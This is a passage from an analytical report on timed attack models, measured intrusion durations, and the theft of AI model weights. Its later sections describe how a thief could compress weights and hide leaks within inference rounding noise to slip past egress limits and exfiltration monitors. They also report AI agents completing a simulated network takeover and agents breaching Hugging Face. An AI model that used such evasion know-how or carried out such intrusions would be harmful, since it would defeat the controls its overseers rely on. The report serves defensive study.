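Probabilities can also stay symbolic. Let f be the rate of getting a foothold, a the rate of getting access, and δ the detection rate. The thief's chance of winning, calculated as in the previous section, is then

f/(f + δ) × a/(a + δ) × e^(−cδ)

The first two factors are a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another. Parametric model checkers can calculate such functions for any finite Markov chain. One method removes the states one at a time. From the foothold, the thief gets access before detection with probability a/(a + δ), so the program deletes the foothold state and adds a direct jump from "outside" to "access" with probability f/(f + δ) × a/(a + δ). It continues until only the start and the end are left.

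Once the formula exists, an analyst can try new rates with little computation. But the formula can be very large. If a hundred exponential stages replace the fixed copying time, the last factor becomes (1 + cδ/100)^(−100), whose denominator is a polynomial of degree 100. According to *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021), the formula can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, even for chains without loops. *Parametric Markov Chains* (2017) reports that solving the chain's linear equations without fractions improves on earlier programs, but this doesn't prevent exponential growth in the worst case. The method also gives only averages and the probability of ever reaching a state. It doesn't cover the probability of success by day 30, which contains exponentials of the rates and so isn't a ratio of polynomials.

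The formula gets more complicated if the attacker can choose between methods. In the previous section's comparison, the exploit gets the thief access unseen with probability 0.80. If the quieter credentials have an unknown detection rate q, they work unseen with probability 1/(1 + 20q), which is higher than 0.80 only if q is below 0.0125. His best chance of getting access unseen is therefore 1/(1 + 20q) below that value and 0.80 above it. The formula for a large model can have a great many such pieces.

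*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact formula with an approximation. The program picks many sets of values at random, calculates the attacker's best result for each, and fits a simple polynomial to the results. It also calculates a margin of error and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the polynomial is within this margin for all but a small fraction of the possible values. The exceptions could include the true values, so the polynomial is better for exploring than for a final decision. The method is for discrete-time models, but an analyst could still use it to estimate the probability that a thief ever succeeds, which depends only on the order of the jumps.

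### Only the ends of a range

Often the analyst doesn't need the formula, because increasing any one input always moves the result in the same direction. The thief's chance of winning falls if any step takes longer or detection speeds up, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends of the input ranges. If the estimates for the foothold, access and detection could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the copying time is known, the thief's chance is between 0.07 and 0.66.

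An analyst has to check that the result moves in only one direction as an unknown rises. It doesn't if the detection rate rises with the square of the copying speed, because the thief then does worse copying for five days than for either two or 20, as the previous section's table showed. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) presents an algorithm that checks this for Markov chains. If the result moves in one direction for some of the unknowns, the analyst can fix those at the ends of their ranges and search only the rest. According to the paper, methods for chains with unknowns handle much smaller models than methods for ordinary chains.

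Researchers have also put ranges on the leaves of attack trees. The query language in *How hard can it be?* lets an analyst enter the cost of exploiting a software flaw as a range from 2 to 10 and ask for the cheapest attack. Dorfhuber and colleagues used ranges with a stated probability of being right and found that they added little computing time for trees of average size.

### Fuzzy numbers

A fuzzy number gives each value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, put fuzzy numbers on the leaves of attack trees. Suppose one step takes 2 days (degree 0.4) or 3 days (degree 1), and the next takes 5 days (degree 1) or 6 days (degree 0.6). A total of 8 days can be 2 + 6 or 3 + 5. Each combination is only as plausible as its less plausible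 part, so the first has degree 0.4 and the second has degree 1. The total takes the higher degree, which is 1.

The calculation goes wrong if it gives the same unknown two different values. In their example, a robber either sneaks into a bank, which takes no time, or breaks in, which takes 5 minutes. He then opens a vault, which takes 50 or 60 minutes, so the fastest attack takes 50 or 60 minutes. If an analyst calculates the two attack times separately and then compares them, 55 minutes also appears as a possible answer, because the comparison pairs a 60-minute vault in the first attack with a 50-minute vault in the second. Working up the tree avoids this mistake when no branches share steps, and the method extends to SEQ gates. They thought trees with shared steps needed a "radically new approach."

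A year later, *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) presented a simple method for fault trees. It cuts each fuzzy number at several degrees, which gives an ordinary range at each degree. A system never becomes more reliable when a component becomes less reliable, so each degree needs only two ordinary calculations, one with every component at the low end of its range and one with every component at the high end. Ten cuts take twenty calculations, which any existing fault tree program can do, even if branches share components. On 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, each analysis took less than three seconds.

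In the weights example, the foothold might take "about 10 days, and certainly between 5 and 20". At degree 0.5 the range is 7.5 to 15 days, and the thief's chance of winning is between 0.29 and 0.37. Over the full range of 5 to 20 days, the chance is between 0.25 and 0.40.

The same shortcut should work for the minimum cost of an attack, which never falls when a step becomes more expensive, but the 2025 paper leaves attack trees with shared steps to future work. It also leaves open when fuzzy numbers are better than probabilities. The weakness of fuzzy numbers is that a degree of 0.5 has no obvious meaning an expert could check against experience, whereas events that an expert gives a 50% probability should happen about half the time.

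### Distributions on the rates

In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (2022), Badings, Jansen and colleagues put a probability distribution on the rates of a continuous-time Markov chain. Their program draws a set of rates, calculates the probability of reaching the target by each of several dates, and repeats this about a hundred times. It then fits a band around the resulting curves. With a hundred curves, there is 99% confidence that a newly drawn set of rates will give a curve inside the widest band at least 79.4% of the time. In one test with 400 curves, the figure was 91.1%.

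These guarantees are conservative. In a test on a factory model with a hundred curves, the guarantee was that at least 86% of curves would fall inside, with 90% confidence. When Badings and colleagues drew another thousand sets of rates, about 96% of the curves did. In another test, treating the whole curve as one object gave a guarantee of 84.8%, while combining separate guarantees for each date gave only 4.5%. The researchers tested models with up to 29 unknown rates, including fault trees.

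Several rates can depend on the same unknown, such as the attacker's skill. A skilled thief is probably quick at both the foothold and access steps. When nobody is looking for him, a thief finishes by day 30 with probability 0.97 if both steps take half as long as estimated, and 0.44 if both take twice as long. Drawing the two durations independently would produce such extremes less often and make the band too narrow.

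The guarantee covers only new draws from the same distribution. If all the experts who supplied the distribution overestimate the company's defences, the band will be in the wrong place, however many curves the program draws.

### When a ranking survives

An owner can choose one defence without knowing the exact probability. The table compares three ways to protect the weights: repairing the flaw behind the exploit, limiting egress so that copying takes twice as long, and training staff so that gaining a foothold takes twice as long.

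| Detection rate per day | No new defence | Repair the flaw | Egress limit | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The thief's chance varies by a factor of about five in the first column, but the egress limit reduces it more than training does in every row. The limit multiplies his chance by e^(−10δ), and training multiplies it by (1 + 10δ)/(1 + 20δ), which is larger at every detection rate. The time needed for access doesn't affect this choice, because it changes both results by the same factor.

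The choice between the repair and the egress limit is less certain. The repair is better below a detection rate of about 0.053 per day, and the egress limit is better above it. The choice also depends on how long the exploit takes. If it took ten days instead of five, the egress limit would be slightly better even at a rate of 0.05, with 0.18 against 0.20 for the repair. An owner who is unsure of the detection rate could reasonably choose between the two on price.

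The analyst should compare the defences under the same assumptions. Across the table, the thief's chance is between 0.05 and 0.52 with the egress limit and between 0.09 and 0.54 with training. Concluding from this overlap that nobody can tell which defence is better would repeat the mistake with the bank vault, because it compares one defence at a high detection rate with the other at a low one.

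Even a ranking that holds for every rate can fail if the model itself is wrong. Suppose the company can notice the thief only while he is copying. Neither the repair nor the training then changes his chance of success, which is 0.61 at a detection rate of 0.05. The egress limit reduces it to 0.37. An analyst who tried every detection rate from 0.02 to 0.10 in the original model would rate the repair at least as highly as the egress limit for about half of them, because varying the rate doesn't correct the model's error about when detection starts.

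## What has been measured about attack durations

Measurements of real attacks could replace some of the guesses in the previous section, but few of them include how long an attacker works on a step before it succeeds, which a timed attack tree needs. Before using a published figure, an analyst needs to know which events mark the start and end of the measured time, whose attacks the figure covers, and which attacks are missing from the data.

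### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested whether intrusion times are exponentially distributed, using all the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Compared with an exponential distribution, a Pareto distribution fitted the time to a computer's first intrusion significantly better, and a log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions significantly better.

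With a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, so some durations can be hundreds of times longer than others. The Pareto distribution is

P(T > t) = (m/t)^a

where m is the shortest possible time and a controls how quickly long times become rare. The hazard rate is a/t, so a computer that has survived for a long time is less likely to be breached tomorrow than a new one. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and a "mean time to compromise" has no value at all.

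A hazard rate can fall because computers differ in how easy they are to breach, even if attackers never get discouraged. Suppose half of a group of computers are careless and attackers breach them at a rate of 0.1 per day, while the other half are well run and have a rate of 0.01. The average rate starts at 0.055. After 30 days, attackers have breached nearly all the careless computers, and the average rate among the remaining computers is 0.016. Holm's result therefore rules out a single exponential distribution for the whole population, but each computer could still have its own constant rate.

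Holm measured calendar time, including months in which nobody attacked, so his result doesn't contradict the 1997 student experiment, in which the times between breaches looked exponential during one phase of the attack. He also found that the time to compromise tends to get shorter with each intrusion on the same computer. A model in which the attacker starts from scratch after every removal may therefore overestimate the time to the next compromise.

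### The durations inside attack simulators

Simulation tools need a probability distribution for the duration of every step, even if nobody has measured one. *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations* (Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt, 2018) presents the Meta Attack Language (MAL), which lets an expert describe once which attack steps are possible against each kind of asset, such as a computer or a user account. A program then builds the attack graph for a particular network, draws a random time for each step and finds the fastest route to each target. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution of the time to compromise.

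MAL's documentation lists ready-made distributions for how long attack steps take. The time for an "easy and certain" step is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 day. The mean is 10 days for a "hard and certain" step and 100 days for a "very hard and certain" one. The "uncertain" versions add a 50% chance that the step never succeeds. A hard and certain step succeeds by day 30 with probability 0.95, and a hard and uncertain one with probability 0.48. An uncertain step has no finite mean, so the analyst has to report the probability that it succeeds by a given date.

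These round numbers resemble the four difficulty levels, each ten times harder than the last, that Ortalo and colleagues used in the 1990s. They represent an expert's judgement, not measured attack times.

Specialised versions of the language can include better estimates, for example from the time-to-compromise formula of McQueen and colleagues. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt updated that formula for the computers that run industrial plant in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. The resulting estimates are more specific, but they are still calculated rather than measured. Running a simulator ten thousand times reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the inputs.

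### Dwell time

Firms that investigate break-ins publish yearly statistics on dwell time, which is how long an intruder was present before somebody noticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days for 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025.

Both figures describe the vendors' own cases, and the customers differ. In the Sophos data, 84% of the organisations have fewer than 1,000 employees. About 69% of the cases came from customers whose networks Sophos already monitored, and their median was two days, compared with five for those that called for help after an incident. Mandiant had more espionage cases in 2025 than in 2024, and the median for those was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage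 and to North Korean workers who get hired under false identities. The median could therefore have risen without any kind of attacker becoming harder to find.

If detection happens at a constant rate, that rate is 0.69 divided by the median dwell time. The table applies this to the thief in the running example who tries both routes to the model weights. Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, so the calculation measures time to detection from the foothold. It also assumes that defenders respond as soon as they detect the thief.

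| Source of the median | Median dwell time | Detection rate per day | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all cases | 3 days | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days | 0.050 | 0.51 |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days | 0.0057 | 0.92 |

The detection rate of 0.05 used in earlier sections matches Mandiant's overall median. But the thief's chance ranges from near zero to near certainty depending on the caseload, so an owner has to decide which kind of intruder he is worried about before any of these medians is useful.

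In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the dwell time ended because the attackers announced themselves, not because the defender found something. The share was 44% among ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. When attackers announce themselves, the dwell time measures how long they took to finish. If detection and announcement both occur at constant rates, the detection rate is only 86% of the figure in the table, or 0.043 per day instead of 0.050.

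It is also often uncertain when an attack began. Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours. An investigator who dates the break-in from the earliest surviving trace may therefore date it too late and underestimate the dwell time.

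Even the starting point of an attack can depend on how it is defined. Some criminal groups break into networks and pass the access to a second group. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. A ransomware gang that uses such access spends almost no time gaining a foothold, although someone else may have worked on it for weeks.

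### Breakout and exfiltration

Vendors also measure breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to their move to another machine. According to CrowdStrike (2026), it averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The average leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, because they have no breakout time.

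The fastest breakout on record is weak evidence of how fast attackers are in general. If breakout times are exponentially distributed, the expected fastest of n is the average divided by n. With an average of 29 minutes, a vendor would expect a record of about 27 seconds after watching 64 breakouts. Records therefore tend to fall as a vendor gains customers, even if attackers don't get faster.

Sophos also reports that intruders tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows service that controls a company's user accounts, a median of 3.4 hours after the attack began. When they copied data out, they did so 78.83 hours after the start, 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack.

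Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, gives a much shorter time of 72 minutes from first access to exfiltration "in the fastest cases". SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) applies this figure to the fastest quarter of intrusions and gives 285 minutes for the year before. If 72 minutes is the 25th percentile, a quarter of the thefts would succeed against a security team that noticed every intruder immediately and took 72 minutes to remove them. The figure is consistent with the 79 hours at Sophos because the slower three-quarters of intrusions could take days.

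The figures of 29 minutes and 3.4 hours are unsuitable as durations for two leaves under a SEQ gate because they come from different groups of victims. The medians of consecutive steps also generally don't add up to the median of the whole sequence. In the running example, the median is 6.9 days for the foothold and 13.9 days for the theft of credentials, which add up to 20.8 days, but the median for the two steps in sequence is 24.6 days.

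Constant rates also don't account for the time of day. Sophos could determine when 321 attacks started, and 37.1% of them began between 11pm and 3am local time. The hourly rate in those four hours was nearly three times the rate in the rest of the day. In its 2025 cases, 88% of the ransomware ran outside business hours, when a response probably takes longer. A model that treats the attack and the response as independent leaves out the attacker's ability to choose the hour when the defender is slowest.

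### Fitting a curve to two numbers

A median and another percentile from the same source narrow down the distribution function, which neither a median nor a record determines alone. The median time to exfiltration in the previous year's edition of the Unit 42 report was about two days. Together with the 285 minutes, this means that a quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration within 4.75 hours and half within about 48 hours.

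An exponential distribution has only one parameter, its rate, and its median is always about 2.4 times its 25th percentile. In these data the median is ten times the 25th percentile, so no rate can match both. An exponential with a median of 48 hours has a 25th percentile of about 20 hours.

The Erlang distribution is worse, because each extra stage brings the median closer to the 25th percentile. With three stages, the median is 1.5 times the 25th percentile.

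A log-normal distribution can match both numbers because it has a separate parameter for the spread. A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = (ln 48 − ln 4.75) / 0.674 = 3.43

A fourth candidate mixes two groups of intruders with exponentially distributed times: 22% who need 32 minutes on average and 78% who need 4.4 days. This is a phase-type distribution whose chain has two states and starts in one or the other. Its three parameters let it also match another figure from the same edition, that 19% of intrusions reached exfiltration within an hour. All four curves in the table have a median of 48 hours.

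| Distribution | Within 1 hour | Within 4.75 hours | Longer than 14 days | Longer than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4% | 7% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Erlang, three stages | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.0001% | Practically zero |
| Log-normal | 13% | 25% | 29% | 21% |
| Two groups | 19% | 25% | 3.4% | 0.09% |

The exponential and Erlang distributions badly underestimate the probability of a fast attack. Under the exponential, a security team that needs an hour to react would expect to lose to about one intruder in 70, but the reported share is nearly one in five. An analyst who knows only the median and fits an exponential to it, because that assumes the least, would make this mistake.

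The log-normal and two-group curves match the same two percentiles, but they differ more than two hundredfold in the probability that an intrusion lasts more than a month before data leave. The log-normal has a mean of almost two years, which comes entirely from long intrusions that neither percentile describes. The two-group curve matches all three figures only because it has three adjustable parameters, so the match is not evidence for its tail. An analyst would need a high percentile, such as the time by which 90% of thefts had begun, to choose between the curves. Sophos publishes its raw data, so this kind of check is possible for its own cases.

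These percentiles are good enough for setting a response-time target, which depends on the fast end of the distribution, but not for estimating how many intruders are still active and undetected after a month.

### Old flaws that stay in use

Another measurement comes from sensors on defenders' computers, which record attacks whether or not they succeed. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams used data that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million systems. They compared pairs of attacks on the same software on the same computer to see whether the second attack used the same vulnerability as the first or a new one. The second attack was more likely to use a new one only after more than two years had passed, and a complete change of vulnerabilities took three to four years.

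Their explanation is that building an exploit has a fixed cost, so an attacker who targets many computers keeps using an old exploit while enough of them remain vulnerable. In their model, patches and antivirus updates arrive on users' computers as random events with constant rates. If a patch takes 200 days on average and an antivirus update that also blocks the exploit takes 300, the combined rate is one per 120 days. After a year, about 5% of computers are still vulnerable, or 48,000 out of a million, and the attacker can target them without paying for a new exploit.

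Incident responders' figures for how soon attackers exploit a flaw differ widely. Sophos found a median of 322 days between the publication of a patch or advisory and the attacker's use of the flaw. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts Mandiant's mean "time to exploit" at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation often starts before a patch exists. The Sophos figure covers attacks on particular victims, while Mandiant's is probably based on the first known use of each flaw anywhere, so the same flaw could have a time of 322 days in Sophos's data and minus seven days in Mandiant's.

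Sophos could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and two-thirds of those involved a single bug in SonicWall firewalls. Sophos's median may therefore reflect SonicWall's firewall customers more than it reflects attackers.

In a timed tree, these results affect the leaf "use an exploit". A mass attacker should need almost no time for this step if the victim has an old, unpatched flaw, and a defender who patches it removes most of that attacker's options. The Symantec data are a poor guide to an attacker who wants one company's secrets and would pay for a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues also distinguish mass attackers from targeted ones, who can study one system and decide whether a new attack is worth building.

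### What AI agents change

Incident responders disagree about whether AI made attacks faster in 2025. Palo Alto Networks attributes the shorter times to AI, and CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by attackers who use AI. Sophos responders found only one verified use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video whose target reported it. Mandiant also saw criminals using AI tools but doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. None of these companies compared the same kind of attack with and without AI, so the speed-up could have other causes, such as the advance preparation behind the 22-second hand-offs.

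Tests of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, give more direct evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do this. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version of the model completed them in 6 of 10.

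Ten attempts is a small sample, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The results do show that an agent can complete the whole sequence unaided.

A small gain in the reliability of each step could explain the improvement. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, an agent would finish 30% of the time with a success probability of 0.963 per step, and 60% of the time with 0.984. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a long SEQ gate still makes any model's overall success sensitive to small changes in each step.

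The network had no active defenders, so an agent could fail noisily without being removed. The results count successes, and the 20 hours is an estimate for a person, so neither gives a distribution of the agent's time. In the race between attack and response, the results give some evidence about whether T is finite, but none about D or R.

The timed models assume that an attacker pursues every route under an OR gate at once, and agents make this more realistic because one person can easily run many copies of a program. If five independent attempts each succeed with probability 0.3, at least one succeeds with probability 0.83. However, copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason, and five attempts would give real defenders more chances to detect the attack than one would.

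OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from July 11, the attack lasted two days, disclosure took five, and attribution took nine. The meaning of "duration" in a database of attacks depends on which of these intervals it records.

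Agents can speed up keyboard work, but not a transfer limited by the speed of the network line. If they make the foothold and access stages of the weights example ten times faster, cutting the average times to 1 day and 0.4 days, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.57, assuming a detection rate of 0.05 per day from the start and an immediate response. Copying still takes ten days, so even an instant break-in would raise the chance only to 0.61.

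## Theft of model weights, 2024–2026

The ten days of copying in the running example are an invented figure, but anyone who knows how large the weights are and how fast data can leave the building can calculate a real one:

shortest copying time = size of the weights / permitted outflow per day

Most secrets are too small for a limit on network traffic to matter, since a password or a customer list leaves in seconds. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in a report on protecting model weights that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. By contrast, an engineer can carry out a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, in their head. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, found the same problem with the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train,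 which can leak in a conversation that a limit on network traffic doesn't slow.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model similar to GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes (TB). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a 1 TB model in a data centre that sends out 1,000 gigabytes (GB) a day. The last two rows are for a thief who compresses the 3.6 TB model before copying it.

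| What the thief copies | At 1,000 GB a day | At 100 GB a day | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 TB | 3.6 days | 36 days | 360 days |
| 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
| 225 GB (16 times smaller than 3.6 TB) | 5 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 113 GB (32 times smaller than 3.6 TB) | 3 hours | 1.1 days | 11 days |

The running example assumes a 1 TB model and an egress limit of 100 GB a day, or about 9 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The transfer times are minimums because they assume the thief can use the whole limit. If customers' traffic leaves only a tenth of it, each transfer takes ten times as long.

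### From upload limits to egress controls

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Hardware-enforced limits on output rate first appear at SL4. RAND also listed physical bandwidth limits among the measures companies should start on soon, because developing them might take around five years.

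Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the same year, went further and considered whether a company could keep the total data it sends out over a model's lifetime below the size of the weights. If so, a thief who controlled every server still could not get the weights out over the network, however long he waited.

A common rule for training gives a model one weight for every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. A model with a trillion weights would have trained on 20 trillion tokens and take up 2 TB. If its customers then had it write another 20 trillion tokens, that text would take up 90 TB at about 4.5 bytes per token, or 45 times the size of the weights. But a company can compress the text by keeping a weaker model, one it doesn't mind losing, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts most of the text, so only the corrections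 need to cross. Redwood Research thought 0.1 bits per token was possible if all went well, which would reduce the total to 0.25 TB, an eighth of the size of the weights.

The proposal's author, who said he was not a security expert, put the chance that compression and upload limits would cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful defence at about 60%. He expected the scheme to work less well for cheaper, heavily used models, which produce far more text for their size. Smaller copies also weaken the guarantee. If a thief can shrink the 2 TB to 0.125 TB, two copies fit in the 0.25 TB, although he would have to use at least half of everything the model ever sends to steal one.

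In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights, as part of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. It gave no figure, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights would take. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-authored two papers, described below, on detecting leaks.

### Surviving the copy

Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who already has access to the weights and only has to get them out. They estimate the outflow he can use each day from how much the service sends to its users and how small a share he could take without standing out. The size of his copy divided by this outflow gives T, the number of days he needs. If the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing him each day, he finishes unseen with probability

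(1 − p)^T

This formula describes the race between attack and detection with a constant detection rate and an immediate response. Setting δ = −ln(1 − p) turns it into e^(−δT), the factor for the copying step in the running example. For small p, δ is almost equal to p, so the 0.1% chance of detection per day that they assume is a detection rate of about 0.001 per day.

The table is calculated from their inputs, using the top of their range for the thief's usable outflow. That outflow depends on what the service sends, since pictures and sound contain far more data than text.

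| Service sends | Usable outflow per day | Full 3.6 TB | Chance | 32 times smaller | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 0.002 | 188 days | 0.83 |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 0.89 | 3.7 days | 0.996 |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 0.994 | 4.4 hours | 0.9998 |

Making the copy k times smaller divides the exponent by k, so a chance of S becomes S^(1/k). For the text service, this takes the thief from almost certain failure to probable success. He would probably have succeeded at the other two services anyway, because at a detection rate of 0.001 the company takes 1,000 days on average to notice him. The median is 693 days, more than five times the 122 days that Mandiant reported for espionage. Brown and colleagues chose this low rate assuming that attackers would keep their activity quiet, and called it "highly situational". At the running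 example's rate of 0.05, shrinking the copy would raise the thief's chance at the service with images from 0.003 to 0.83.

They concede that p should rise when the thief sends data faster, but their model leaves this out. It also leaves out the computing he must do on the company's own servers to prepare the smaller copy, which somebody might notice.

### How small a copy can get

The factor of 32 is an assumption. In the experiments, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. A copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 scored 54.9%. Brown and colleagues call this copy 16 times smaller, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A copy about 28 times smaller than the original scored 48.4%.

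A model with 7 billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% with a copy about ten times smaller, though it received only a twentieth as much training to restore it. The claim that larger models may shrink by a factor of 100 or more is based on how closely the numbers in the small copy matched the originals, not on a test of whether a model that small still worked. A factor of 14 to 16 is therefore the best supported, and only for a model about a thousandth of the size that a thief would want.

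Even this undoes a tight egress limit, since a company would have to cut its outflow 16-fold to restore the original copying time. Training a model to resist compression helped little, adding 3% to 10% to the cost of compressing it. Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. It doesn't change T, D or R, because it helps only after the theft.

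### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes by speed. A fast theft ends before people can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to notice it and step in. A slow one takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

Here, a theft is fast if the copying time is shorter than the response time, and slow if it is longer than the useful life of the weights. A defender wants every theft to be slow. An egress limit lengthens the copying time, but it also restricts paying customers, so Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to slow down only the thief.

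The method relies on a company being able to repeat its model's work. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of past answers, reruns the model with the same random numbers, and checks whether it would have produced the same text. A compromised server that leaks data through its answers has to change what the model would have written. Answers from uncompromised servers also differ from the rerun, because rounding varies slightly between machines, and a thief can hide data only within that margin. Checking takes less computing time than answering, because the model reads a finished text faster than it writes one.

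For one model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that a thief who stays within the margin can use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. This slows him down at least 200 times, so the theft of the 1 TB model takes more than 200 days instead of one. (The paper prints the traffic as "1000Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the one-day figure requires gigabytes.)

The bound holds only if the checking server and the logs can be trusted, the thief cannot predict which answers the company will check, and he has no other way to get the weights out. The measurements come from 500 ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a thief might find prompts that let him smuggle out more data.

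Their analysis also assumes that the weights can't be made smaller. If the thief can shrink the 1 TB by a factor of 16, the theft takes 12 or 13 days instead of 200, which puts it back in the intermediate regime. The two papers don't contradict each other, but a company that relies on the 200-fold slowdown should estimate the theft time from the size of the smallest useful copy.

### Alarms that add up the evidence

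An alarm should go off when a thief exceeds the margin, but false alarms are hard to avoid. Rinberg and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 10^−2 in their abstract but 10^−2 per cent, a hundredth of that, later on. Their rule classifies single tokens, and a day's output of 1,000 GB of text contains about 220 billion of them. Even the lower rate would flag about 22 million honest tokens a day if the company checked everything. They left open how to combine the flags into a decision to act.

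In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tried the simplest policy, which raises the alarm at the first token the rule flags as dangerous. Within 250 answers, it raised a false alarm in 98% to 100% of simulated streams of honest traffic. It also missed every leak by a thief who couldn't see the model's random numbers.

Their own monitor accumulates evidence across answers. It looks for departures from the expected text at points where the model's choice wasn't close, since rounding rarely changes those choices. The evidence score starts at 1, and the alarm sounds if it reaches 200. Each answer with an unusual departure multiplies the score by more than 1, and each answer without one leaves it unchanged or lowers it slightly. For honest traffic, the chance of ever reaching 200 is provably at most 1 in 200, however long the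 monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring honest behaviour brings the limit on the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The guarantee holds only while customers' questions and the company's hardware and software stay as they were during calibration.

The monitor always caught the thief who couldn't see the random numbers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who can see them leaks more slowly and is harder to catch.

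| Model | Leak, in bits per token | Streams with an alarm within 250 answers | Median answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% | 204, among the 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | None | No alarm |

The detection rate therefore depends on how fast the thief leaks, which the formula (1 − p)^T ignores. Between the second and third rows, the leak speeds up 1.8 times and the alarm comes 2.8 times sooner. The detection rate thus rises more than in proportion to the leak speed and close to its square, and when it rises with the square, copying slowly is safer than copying moderately fast. An answer averages about 450 tokens, so the faster thief has leaked roughly 80 bytes when the alarm sounds, compared with 120 for the slower one. Both amounts are negligible next to a terabyte, but either is enough for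 a password, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the monitor doesn't protect small secrets.

The last row is less reassuring because that model's honest servers depart from the expected text so often that the leak doesn't stand out. But the theft would need billions of answers, and a test of 250 doesn't show whether an alarm would come later. The simulated streams also reuse a single set of 250 answers for each model and setting.

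### The running example with published figures

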